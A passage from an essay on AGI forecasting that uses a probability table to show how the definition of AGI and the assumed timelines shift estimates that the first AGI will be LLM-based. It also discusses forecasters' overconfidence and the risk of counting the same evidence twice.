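| | Improved Llama | Reasoning from a text-trained model | Contains an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
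| AGI probably early | 43% | 68% | 93% |
| Original dates | 27% | 50% | 87% |
| AGI probably late | 15% | 36% | 82% |

Changing the dates shifts the estimates in the middle column by 32 points, while changing the definition shifts those in the middle row by 60. Two people who give 27% and 87% might therefore disagree only about the definition.

These inputs are guesses, and most people are too confident in theirs. In late 2024, Carlini asked his readers questions about AI and had them give ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed that many of these ranges had to be wrong, even before the answers were known. On one question, about how an AI system would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that any possible result would fall outside at least half of them, although readers could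 have given ranges as wide as 0% to 100%. Carlini found the same overconfidence on all his questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought LLMs were a fad.

### Why short timelines and LLMs go together

The same estimates also give the chance of AGI before 2030 for each answer to whether the first AGI is LLM-based. If it is, the chance is 0.255 / 0.50, or 51%, because 0.255 of the 0.50 probability that the first AGI is LLM-based comes from the years before 2030. If it isn't, the chance is 0.30 × 0.15 / 0.50, or 9%. So this forecaster should raise the chance of AGI before 2030 from 30% to 51% if convinced that the first AGI will be LLM-based, and lower it to 9% if convinced that it won't be.

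This is why people's dates for AGI tend to be related to their opinions of LLMs. A new design needs time, so a later date leaves more room for one. Opinions of LLMs also affect the dates, because someone who thinks today's models are nearly good enough will expect AGI soon. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) makes a similar, sensible guess about the answers to a poll of researchers at a workshop. Those who expected AGI within a year or two might feel that current systems need only finishing touches, while those who expected to wait over twenty years might doubt the whole approach.

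It also means that a short timeline and confidence in LLMs often rest on the same evidence. Someone who thinks early AGI is more likely because LLMs are improving quickly counts that evidence twice if they then cite the early date as a separate reason to expect AGI to come from an LLM.

The reason for a shorter timeline also affects the estimate. Suppose AMI Labs demonstrated a JEPA system that learned office jobs from a few hours of video. Our forecaster might then give a 60% chance of AGI before 2030, as in the early row of the table, but would also have to lower the chance that AGI is LLM-based, perhaps to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 for the three periods. The probability of the path claim would then be about 35%, half the earlier result for the same dates.
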